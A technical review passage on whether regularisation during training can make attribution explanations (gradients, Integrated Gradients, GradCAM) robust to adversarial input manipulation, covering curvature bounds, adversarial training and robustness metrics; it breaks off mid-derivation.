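# Regularisation for robust attribution explanations: which techniques work, for which explanation methods, and at what cost

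## The open question and the background it needs

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to it. The full set of scores, called the attribution map, is usually shown as a heat map over the input. These maps can be fragile. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to the pixels of a dog photograph. The network's classification did not change, but the heat map now matched the one for a photograph of a cat. In another demonstration, they made the heat map spell out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

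The attack is an optimisation. Write $g(x)$ for the network's output on an image $x$, $h(x)$ for the attribution map, and $h^t$ for the map the attacker wants. Gradient descent then searches for an altered image $x_{adv}$ that minimises

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second holds the output in place, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. One obstacle is the ReLU, a function in most image networks that leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a search that relies on changes in the gradient gets no signal. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, then tested the resulting image on the original network. They did this for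 100 random images with each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. No classifications changed, and the median shift in the output was on the order of 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit the first attack on explanations to Ghorbani and colleagues, also in 2019. That attack moved the input step by step in whatever direction changed the explanation most, without aiming for a target map. No pixel could move by more than a small $\epsilon$, and the predicted class had to stay the same. The resulting change in the map was unstructured. Dombrowski and colleagues added the more worrying finding that an attacker can choose the replacement map.

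Baniecki and Biecek trace the weakness to the network itself more than to the explanation method, and Dombrowski and colleagues identify the network's curvature as one important cause. If so, training the model differently might remove the weakness. Regularisation takes this approach, and here it means any change to training that steers the model towards a desired property besides accuracy. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK* (2024), left open whether regularisation can stabilise explanation methods in general, and whether it can do so with acceptable trade-offs.

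Other defences leave the model unchanged and smooth the explanation afterwards. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the maps of typically about 50 noisy copies of the input, so each explanation takes about 50 times as much computation. Regularisation adds computation during training instead, and producing an explanation takes no more than before.

### How attribution methods compute their scores

What a regulariser has to hold still depends on where the scores come from, and the families differ a good deal.

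The simplest method uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the model's score for the predicted class with respect to each input feature. It measures how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in that feature. The gradient describes the whole behaviour of a linear model, but for a deep network it is noisy and scattered. The usual version for images, Simple Gradients, takes the absolute value and keeps only each pixel's largest value across the colour channels. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, points out that these seemingly harmless steps remove some mathematical properties of the raw gradient, and that related work often overlooks this.

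Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, often an all-black image, to the actual input $x$. With $f$ for the model's class score, feature $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Many robustness proofs rely on this property, called completeness. The user chooses the baseline, and a different baseline gives different scores.

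GradCAM works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. GradCAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the grids together and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The result is a smooth blob over an object such as a dog or cat, which people find easy to read. Because the map is a weighted sum of the grids, it depends on the network's internal activations as well as its gradients.

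Propagation methods send the prediction backwards through the network under rules of their own. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the output neuron starts with its own activation as "relevance". Each neuron $k$ then hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the basic rule, neuron $j$ with activation $a_j$ and connecting weight $w_{jk}$ receives

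$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k .$$

The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, down to the pixels. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, so "LRP" refers to a family of methods.

Attention-based maps apply to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into pieces and, in every layer, computes how much weight each piece gives to every other piece. Attention Rollout multiplies these weights across the layers to estimate how much of each input piece reaches the output.

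The remaining methods don't need access to the model's internals. LIME divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the class probability for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses that model's weights as the scores. Noppel reports that LIME queries the original model about 2,000 times per explanation by default.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players, and treats the features as the players. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when that feature joins a group of others, taken over all orders in which the features could join. Calculating this requires a rule for what input the model receives when a feature is absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out two common rules. One replaces the absent features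 with values from a reference distribution, and the other averages over inputs that have the same values for the features that are present. The two rules give the same answer only when the features are statistically independent, and pixels in an image are not independent.

So the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If explanations differ this much without an attack, a defence that stabilises one method's explanations may do little for another's.

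### What an adversary may want

When a system gives both a prediction and an explanation, an attacker can try to change, keep, or ignore each one. Noppel and Wressnegger sorted attacks by these choices, and Noppel later added the case in which the attacker cares only about the explanation.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | change | ignore |
| Explanation-only | ignore | change |
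| Prediction-preserving | keep | change |
| Dual | change | change |
| Explanation-preserving | change | keep |

A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but not the prediction, as when an image of a dog is still classified as a dog but gets the cat's heat map. A doctor who consults the map to see why a model flagged a scan would get a correct diagnosis with a false reason. In a dual attack, both outputs are wrong, and the false explanation may well make the wrong prediction look plausible. An explanation-preserving attack aims for a wrong prediction with a normal-looking map, for instance to get past a monitor that flags suspicious explanations.

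These goals call for different defences. Regularisation for robust explanations is mostly meant to keep the map from changing. That is clearly right against a prediction-preserving attack, because the model still predicts "dog" and the map should still show the reasons for "dog". When the prediction changes from "dog" to "cat", however, one would expect the map to change too. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that keeping explanations fixed also helps the explanation-preserving attacker, who wants the map to stay the same. They doubt that one notion of robustness can serve against every adversary. Anyone claiming that a technique "works" therefore needs to name the attack.

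This report covers attacks that alter the input, as all five of these can. An attacker can also tamper with the model. Heo and colleagues retrained networks so that they showed a chosen map for any input. Regularisation can't prevent this, because it presupposes that the defender trains the model. An attacker who alters only the input can't change the trained model, though researchers usually assume the attacker knows all its weights.

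### Building robustness into training

Training adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, so as to make a loss small. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on the training examples. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The plainest form of regularisation adds a penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta).$$

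$R$ measures something unwanted, such as the distance between the attribution map of an image and the map of a slightly altered copy. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises $R$. When $\lambda$ is zero, training proceeds as usual. As $\lambda$ grows, the optimiser sacrifices more accuracy to reduce the penalty, and it may do so in trivial ways. For example, a model that returns the same map for every input would bring this $R$ to zero, but its explanations would be worthless.

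Penalties on explanations also tend to require a lot of computation. If the map is an input gradient, $R$ already contains a derivative. Training must then differentiate $R$ again with respect to the weights, so every update involves second derivatives.

Adversarial training takes another route. Researchers developed it against attacks on predictions, and in its basic form it is a minimum over the weights of a maximum over perturbations:

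$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of input $x$, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The condition under the maximum limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$. Noppel uses 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

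Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice training alternates between two phases. The first holds the weights fixed and attacks the current model by moving the inputs in several small steps that raise the loss, projecting them back into the permitted range after each step. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, and Madry and colleagues made it the standard in 2018. The second phase holds the perturbed inputs fixed and updates the weights to classify them correctly. The loop repeats for every batch, and the attack steps account for most of the added computing time.

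This is ordinary adversarial training because the formula has no explanation term, and any benefit for attribution maps is a side effect. Explanation-aware adversarial training includes the distance between maps in the objective. Noppel separates the loss that the simulated attacker maximises from the loss that the defender minimises, and either can contain an explanation term. For instance, a defender might generate inputs that distort the map, then penalise the distortion while still training the model to predict the right label.

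### The question and its 2026 successor

Noppel and Wressnegger presented their survey at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Its section on robust training covers penalties on curvature and on the size of the weights, then several schemes that train on altered inputs. The section ends with the sixth of the survey's open research questions, which has two parts: "What are effective and efficient regularization techniques for general explanation methods?" and "How can we reduce the required computational efforts of current approaches?"

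The survey gives reasons for both parts. Theoretical work on robust explanations had concentrated on the raw input gradient, and its results do not directly apply to the methods people use, which take absolute values, merge colour channels or use activations. It was also unclear whether all gradient-based methods were equally vulnerable. Noppel and Wressnegger describe penalties on second derivatives as computationally demanding. They say that the full matrix of second derivatives takes too much computation to use without approximation, and that straightforward adversarial training for explanations is computationally heavy because it differentiates several times.

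Two years later, Noppel updated the survey in a chapter of a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The chapter no longer ends its discussion of robust training with this question, and number six on the new list concerns detectors and filters for manipulated inputs. Noppel instead asks the narrower question of how far explanation-aware adversarial training improves robustness against manipulated inputs. The experiments cover one explanation method, GradCAM, and one dataset of small images, CIFAR-10. Within those limits, Noppel concludes that ordinary adversarial training does about as well with much less computation. This surprising result partly answers the 2024 question, but leaves it almost entirely open for "general explanation methods".

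The original question is better treated as three. The first is which techniques work, which has to be settled separately for each attack because a model can give stable maps under random noise and still fail when someone searches for the worst perturbation. The second is which explanation methods they work for. Success with input gradients is weak evidence about GradCAM and weaker still about SHAP. The third is what drawbacks the techniques have, including any loss of clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test inputs) and added computing time. The computing time also depends on the explanation method. For example, a penalty that recomputed a default LIME explanation for every training image would add some 2,000 passes through the model per image at every training step.

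## Why a small input change can move an explanation

An input gradient is the slope of the model's output at one point. A small change to the input can change this slope a lot while barely changing the output, just as a step across a sharp ridge can reverse the slope at almost the same height. Second derivatives measure how quickly the slope changes. For an input with $d$ features they form a $d \times d$ matrix, the input Hessian, whose entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which component $i$ of the gradient changes as feature $j$ changes. Most regularisers for robust explanations are designed to keep this matrix small, so that a small step changes the gradient only slightly.

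### From curvature to a bound

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the model's score $g(x)$ for the predicted class and the attribution map $h(x) = \nabla g(x)$. Join the original input $x$ to the altered input $x'$ by any smooth path $\gamma(t)$, with $\gamma(0) = x$ and $\gamma(1) = x'$. At time $t$ the path has velocity $\dot\gamma(t)$, and by the chain rule the gradient changes at the rate $H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)$. Adding up these changes gives the total change in the map:

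$$h(x') - h(x) = \int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\,dt .$$

This is exact whenever $g$ is twice differentiable. To turn it into a limit, take the length of both sides. The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, and a matrix can't stretch a vector by more than the matrix's norm. So if $\|H\|$ is at most $H^*$ along the path, and the path has length $L(\gamma)$, then

$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \;\le\; \int_0^1 \|H(\gamma(t))\|\,\|\dot\gamma(t)\|\,dt \;\le\; H^* L(\gamma).$$

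For a straight path, the gradient can change by at most $H^*\|x' - x\|$. For example, if $H^* = 10$ and the perturbation has length 0.1, this limit is 1.

Dombrowski and colleagues use the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue also gives a valid bound and is never larger than the Frobenius norm. If all the eigenvalues had the same absolute value, the Frobenius norm for a standard ImageNet input of 150,528 values would be about 388 times that value. Wang, Wang and colleagues use the tighter eigenvalue bound in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, and treat the Hessian as approximately constant in a small ball around $x$. A small step along the corresponding eigenvector changes the gradient the most.

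An earlier theorem, in the 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues, covers an attacker who keeps the output exactly constant and so moves along a surface of equal output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns wherever the surface bends. It can turn by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. On a folded surface, that distance can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so nearly identical images can have very different gradients. The theorem requires the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum, because the curvature of the surface is the Hessian along the surface divided by that length. The 2020 bound is more realistic because it doesn't require a constant output, and real attacks shift the output slightly.

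Both results are only upper bounds. A large Hessian allows a large change in the map but does not guarantee one, because contributions along the path can cancel. The bounds also assume that $g$ remains the score of the same class. When an attack changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat", the map switches from one class's gradient to the other's and can change abruptly even when both scores have very low curvature. The bounds therefore cover attacks that preserve the prediction, but not dual attacks.

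### What the weights and the activation contribute

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work the bound out for the smallest possible network, $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, with one weight vector $w$ and one smooth activation function $\sigma$. Its gradient is $\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,w$. A step from $x$ to $x'$ changes only the factor in front of $w$. By the mean-value theorem, that factor changes by at most the largest value of $|\sigma''|$ times $|w \cdot (x' - x)|$, and the last quantity is at most $\|w\|\,\|x' - x\|$. Hence

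$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \sup|\sigma''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x' - x\| .$$

The weights affect the limit in two ways, by setting both the gradient's length and how far the step moves $w \cdot x$, so halving them cuts the limit to a quarter. This agrees with the path bound, since the model's Hessian is $\sigma''(w \cdot x)\,ww^\top$.

Dombrowski and colleagues had already derived a version for fully connected networks with $L$ layers. Write $n_l$ for the Frobenius norm of layer $l$'s weight matrix. If the activation has slope at most $S_1$ and second derivative at most $S_2$, then

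$$\|H\|_F \;\le\; S_2 \sum_{m=1}^{L} S_1^{\,L+m-2}\,(n_1 n_2 \cdots n_m)^2\; n_{m+1} \cdots n_L .$$

Each term comes from the curvature in one layer $m$. A second derivative involves two input features, and the influence of each passes through layers 1 to $m$, so the weights of those layers appear squared. The two influences combine at layer $m$, so the weights above it appear only once. The formula shows which quantities to reduce, but it's far too loose to predict anything. For six layers whose matrices each have norm 10, the largest term contains a factor of $10^{12}$.

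Integrated Gradients behaves differently. For the single-layer model with baseline $u$, its map is

$$\phi(x) = A(x)\,\big[(x - u) \odot w\big], \qquad A(x) = \int_0^1 \sigma'\big(w \cdot (u + \alpha(x - u))\big)\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $A(x)$ is the average slope between the baseline and the input. A step to $x'$ changes both factors. Bhusal and colleagues separate the two changes by adding and subtracting a mixed product, and obtain

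$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \;\le\; \Big(\sup|\sigma'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12 \sup|\sigma''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - u\|\Big)\,\|x' - x\| .$$

The curvature term resembles the one for the gradient, but has a factor of ½ because a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline moves only $\alpha$ times as far as the input does. The extra term contains the slope but no curvature. For example, a linear model has gradient $w$ everywhere, but Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - u_i)$, which changes with $x_i$. This change is correct because the score measures the contribution of moving away from the baseline, and the input has moved. Reducing the model's curvature can't remove this part of the change.

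Bhusal and colleagues call the dependence on the baseline distance $\|x - u\|$ benign, and a tighter bound supports them. The length of $(x - u) \odot w$ is at most $\|w\|$ times the largest single difference $|x_i - u_i|$, which can't exceed 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The formula has the larger factor $\|x - u\|$ because of a loose step in its derivation. That factor is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image with all its 3,072 values at 0.5 and a black baseline.

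In deep networks, the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients depends on the Hessian at every point between the baseline and the input, so low curvature around the input isn't enough to keep the explanation stable. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of a ridge in the model's output. The straight lines from the baseline to these inputs can pass through regions with very different gradients.

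### A worked example with two neurons

The gradient of the single-layer model always points along $w$. With a softplus activation a perturbation can lengthen or shorten it, but never turn it, so the relative scores of the features stay fixed. It takes at least two neurons to rearrange a map. Consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{softplus}(2x_1) + \mathrm{softplus}(2x_2), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta s}).$$

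The sharpness $\beta$ controls how closely the softplus follows the ReLU. The softplus's slope rises from 0 to 1 around $s = 0$, gradually for small $\beta$ and abruptly for large $\beta$. The inputs $a = (0.1, -0.1)$ and $b = (-0.1, 0.1)$ give the same output for every $\beta$, because swapping the two features leaves the sum unchanged.

| | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $a$ | (1.76, 0.24) | (1.10, 0.90) |
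| Gradient at $b$ | (0.24, 1.76) | (0.90, 1.10) |
| Cosine between the gradients | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Angle between the gradients | 75° | 11° |
| Length of the change | 2.15 | 0.282 |
| Limit from the Hessian | 2.83 | 0.283 |
| Top feature | flips | flips |

The limit follows from the Hessian and the distance between $a$ and $b$. The softplus has second derivative at most $\beta/4$, and the factor of 2 inside each neuron multiplies this by 4, so the diagonal Hessian has entries of at most $\beta$. The straight line from $a$ to $b$ has length 0.283.

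Regularising curvature helps because the gradient turns less when curvature is lower. The same input change turns the gradient by 75 degrees in the sharp network but by only 11 degrees in the smooth one. The actual change is close to the limit in both networks.

However, the ranking flips in both networks. A limit on the size of the change guarantees the order of two features only if the gap between their scores exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ times the limit. In the smooth network the gap is 0.20, but it would have to exceed 0.40. An image has thousands of pixels, many with nearly equal scores, so a map's highest-ranked pixels can change places while its cosine similarity to the original map stays close to 1. The flip is accurate, because the output responds more strongly to the first feature at $a$ and to the second at $b$.

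The smoother network outputs 1.40 at both inputs, compared with 0.23 for the sharp one, so its steadier gradient explains a different function. A low $\beta$ also doesn't guarantee a smooth function, since $\mathrm{softplus}(2x)$ with $\beta = 10$ equals one tenth of $\mathrm{softplus}(20x)$ with $\beta = 1$. A network could undo the smoothing by enlarging its first-layer weights and shrinking its last-layer ones. Dombrowski and colleagues examined this possibility in 2020 and found that networks trained from scratch did not undo the smoothing this way.

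### Why ReLU networks need separate treatment

As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the softplus approaches the ReLU. The gradients at $a$ and $b$ approach $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, which are orthogonal, and the bound from the Hessian goes to infinity. Yet the Hessian of the ReLU network is zero at both $a$ and $b$.

A ReLU network's logits, the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities, are piecewise linear. They consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient jumps and the Hessian doesn't exist. The kinks take up no volume, so a randomly chosen input almost never lies on one, but a path between two inputs can easily cross several. On the path from $a$ to $b$ through $(0.1, 0.1)$, the second neuron switches on as $x_2$ passes zero, and the gradient jumps from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$. The first neuron then switches off as $x_1$ passes zero, and the gradient becomes $(0, 2)$. The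 gradient changes only at these two points, so an integral of the ordinary Hessian along the path would miss the change completely.

Dombrowski and colleagues repair the argument by treating the ReLU's second derivative as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike with no width and an area of one. When integrated, each spike contributes the jump in slope at its kink, so the resulting bound depends on the weights and on the number of kinks that the path crosses. Unlike the smooth bound, it doesn't shrink in proportion to the distance, because an arbitrarily short step over one kink still produces the full jump. The zero Hessian that gives an attacker's search no gradient to follow also makes a penalty on the logits' second derivatives useless for training.

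Log-probabilities offer a way round it. A classifier converts its logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, so the log-probability of class $j$ is $z_j - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The second part curves even where every logit is flat. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the exact Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the labelled class, for ReLU networks:

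$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top .$$

Here $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the logits' input gradients, so the formula needs only first derivatives. The curvature in any direction is the variance of the classes' slopes in that direction, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It is zero if one class has all the probability. The probabilities also curve. *TASTE* (2026), which presents a detector for inputs unlike the training data, uses the formula to compute the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries from the logits' first derivatives. A regression model without a smooth output function has no such curvature.

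Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, explain negative log-probabilities instead of logits. They do this to connect attribution robustness with research on training dynamics, but it also gives them non-zero second derivatives in ReLU networks. They can therefore search for attacks on these networks without first replacing ReLU with softplus.

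The kinks remain even though the Hessian is non-zero. Suppose the two-neuron ReLU network gives the logit for "cat", and the logit for "dog" is always zero. The probability of "cat" is then 0.55 at both $a$ and $b$. The gradient of its log-probability is $(0.90, 0)$ at $a$ and $(0, 0.90)$ at $b$, so the two gradients are still at right angles. The formula gives a curvature of 0.99 at $a$, all of it along $x_1$. This curvature measures how the gradient grows or shrinks as $x_1$ changes, but doesn't reflect the change in its direction between $a$ and $b$.

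Large classifiers can behave similarly. Singla and colleagues prove that when a prediction is very confident and there are many classes, the loss Hessian has essentially one direction, parallel to the gradient. Within a flat piece, a small step therefore mostly rescales the gradient, and a map that shows only relative brightness looks almost the same. Changes in the gradient's direction must come from the kinks between pieces, so a small loss Hessian at one input is weaker evidence of a stable map than the smooth bound implies.

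In a network with smooth activations, the logits also have curvature with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues split the Hessian into a softmax part, given by the formula above, and a part containing the logits' second derivatives. They treat the second part as negligible for confident predictions because the coefficients on those derivatives approach zero, but the softmax part approaches zero too. With two classes, both parts contain the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, so confidence alone doesn't justify dropping either. They also cite earlier evidence that the softmax part dominates the largest eigenvalues, which is a better argument, though they state it for curvature with respect to the network's weights rather than the input.

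### Where the bound stops

Most maps that people look at take absolute values and merge the colour channels. The bound still holds after these steps, though it may be looser. Taking absolute values never increases the difference between two numbers, and neither does taking the largest absolute value across channels. Summing absolute values over three channels, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, loosens the bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt{3}$. However, the integral no longer gives the exact change in the map. For example, a component that goes from 0.5 to −0.5 changes by 1, but its absolute value stays the same.

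Rescaling the map is more troublesome. Dombrowski and colleagues divide each map by its total, and Mehrpanah and colleagues scale it to length one, on the grounds that the pattern matters more than the overall magnitude. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 0.1 leaves every predicted class the same. It shrinks the gradient, the Hessian and the limit on the gradient's change tenfold, but the rescaled heat map is exactly as fragile as before. After scaling to length one, the distance between two gradients $h$ and $h'$ is at most $2\|h' - h\| / (\|h\| + \|h'\|)$. The map's fragility therefore depends on the curvature relative to the size of the gradient, and a regulariser that shrinks both may achieve little.

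A perturbation can change a GradCAM map through the activation grids as well as their gradient-based weights, so the input Hessian is no longer the right measure of the map's sensitivity. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last convolutional block feeds an average over positions followed by a single linear layer. The gradient of a logit with respect to each grid cell is therefore constant, and the GradCAM weights do not change with the input. The map still moves because the activations do, by an amount that depends on the slope of the layers below. As with Integrated Gradients, a model could have no curvature between input and logit and still produce a GradCAM map that shifts with the input.

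The argument applies only to methods that use input gradients. Wang and colleagues exclude layer-wise relevance propagation and perturbation methods from their analysis, Bhusal and colleagues leave LIME and SHAP as an open question, and Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that input curvature doesn't govern the robustness of attention maps.

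## How robustness is measured and what a score leaves out

A bound on curvature limits the distance between two gradients. Published evaluations also use overlaps, rank correlations and attack success rates, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of maps. In the formulas below, $h$ is the attribution map of an input $x$, and $h'$ is the map of a slightly altered input $x'$, each with $d$ scores.

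### Comparing two maps

The L2 distance is the ordinary length of the difference, $\|h' - h\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (h'_i - h_i)^2}$. Its square divided by $d$ is the mean squared error. Both depend on the scale of the scores. The cosine distance avoids this by comparing only directions:

$$1 - \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|} .$$

Top-k overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scored features in each of two maps. It equals $|S_k \cap S'_k| / k$, where $S_k$ and $S'_k$ are the two sets of features. Common choices are $k = 100$ for small images and $k = 1{,}000$ for larger ones. Two unrelated maps with $d$ features overlap by about $k/d$ on average.

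Rank correlations use the whole order. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the features' ranks. Kendall's takes every pair of features and counts the pairs in the same order in both maps, $C$, and the pairs in opposite order, $D$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2} .$$

Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) prefers it to Spearman's because its values were consistently lower and agreed better with visual inspection. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the proportion of pairs in the same order. That proportion would be 0.5 for unrelated maps, where $\tau$ is 0, so interpreting a score requires knowing which scale the paper uses.

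Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from image processing and compares small patches. For a patch $p$ of one map and the matching patch $q$ of the other, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{pq}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + c_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + c_2)}{(\mu_p^2 + \mu_q^2 + c_1)(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2)} .$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical maps.

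Scores from these measures can conflict even for a map with only four features. An example is the map $h = (0.51, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48)$ compared with two altered maps.

| | (0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51) | (0.91, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.045 | 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall's correlation | −1 | 1 |

The map on the left is about nine times closer to $h$ by L2 distance, yet its order is completely reversed. A defence can therefore keep L2 changes tiny while the order of the features that a user sees as most important still changes, as it did in the smooth two-neuron network. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, report a similar problem with L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. Maps at the same L1 distance from the original had very different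 Kendall correlations. They recommend cosine similarity instead, but it doesn't help with near-ties like those in the left-hand map.

### From pairs of maps to a score for a model

To score a model, an evaluator has to choose the altered inputs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the worst one within a radius $r$. Their max-sensitivity is

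$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|h(x') - h(x)\| .$$

In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) instead score models by what an attack achieves. They attacked GradCAM maps of CIFAR-10 images and measured the distance between maps by mean squared error. "Vulnerability" is the average distance between the attacked image's map and the clean image's map. "Forgeability" is the average distance between the attacked image's map and the map the attacker wants, so a high value is good for the defender, despite the name.

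Because a mean squared error of 0.08, for example, is hard to interpret, Hahnemann and colleagues also report a fooling rate, the share of attacked maps whose distance from the target is below a threshold. Seven people judged whether sample maps were close enough to the target to count as fooled, and the researchers chose the threshold that best reproduced the majority's judgements. When the target was a square, this threshold was 0.084. The judges agreed well about the square, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For a target that highlighted the left half of the image, kappa was only 0.45, so fooling rates for that target are less certain.

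### Random noise and deliberate search

Nobody can compute max-sensitivity exactly for a deep network. An evaluator can try random perturbations and keep the largest change in the explanation, or use gradients to search for a perturbation that changes it a lot, as an attacker would. Both methods give a lower bound on the true maximum, but random sampling usually gives a much lower one.

In high dimensions, a random step can change the gradient much less than a worst-case step of the same length. Suppose the input Hessian has a single large eigenvalue $\lambda$. A step of length $r$ along its eigenvector changes the gradient by $\lambda r$. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072} = 0.018$ with the eigenvector, so a random step of length $r$ changes the gradient by only about $0.018\lambda r$, or 1/55 as much.

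*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) tested both random noise and attacks on Integrated Gradients maps of ordinarily trained networks. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the top-100 overlap averaged 0.75 after random noise and about 0.40 after an attack of the same maximum size. On Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), the values were 0.54 and about 0.40. The gap varies too much between datasets to convert a noise score into an attack score.

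A defence can also do well against noise but fail against a search for changes that alter the explanation while preserving the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues tested CRC, which trains on random perturbations, and ATEX, which trains on perturbations perpendicular to the gradient. Neither uses worst-case perturbations in training, and neither withstood such a search.

Even a search underestimates the danger if it stops too early. When Hahnemann and colleagues attacked the prediction and the map together, the model's accuracy reached its final level quickly, but the map needed at least 200 steps to get as close to the target as it would go. They used 500 steps in their final tests. The difference is plausible because a prediction only has to cross into another class, while a map has to match the target everywhere. A search that stops after 50 steps can therefore leave the map far from the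 target. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) used 50 steps. It attacked Integrated Gradients without a target map, so 50 may have been enough, but checking this would require a plot of attack strength against the number of steps.

A robustness score also depends on the attacker's objective. In their first dual attack, Hahnemann and colleagues combined the distance to the target map with the cross-entropy of the correct label, which the attack tried to raise. Cross-entropy can grow without limit, so it outweighed the explanation term, and the attack fooled only 23 per cent of the maps. When they aimed at the most probable wrong class instead, the fooling rate rose to 99 per cent. The models were undefended in both cases, so an evaluator who had tried only the first objective would have wrongly concluded that most of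 the maps were safe.

### Perfect scores for useless explanations

An explanation method that returned the same map for every input would have zero max-sensitivity, zero vulnerability and perfect top-k overlap. Yeh and colleagues show that this constant explanation, though vacuous, is the best possible by sensitivity alone. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that training can also favour it when a penalty compares the retrained model's maps only with one another.

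They therefore compare the retrained model with the original one. Let $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be the two models' maps, $\Delta$ the mean squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over test images:

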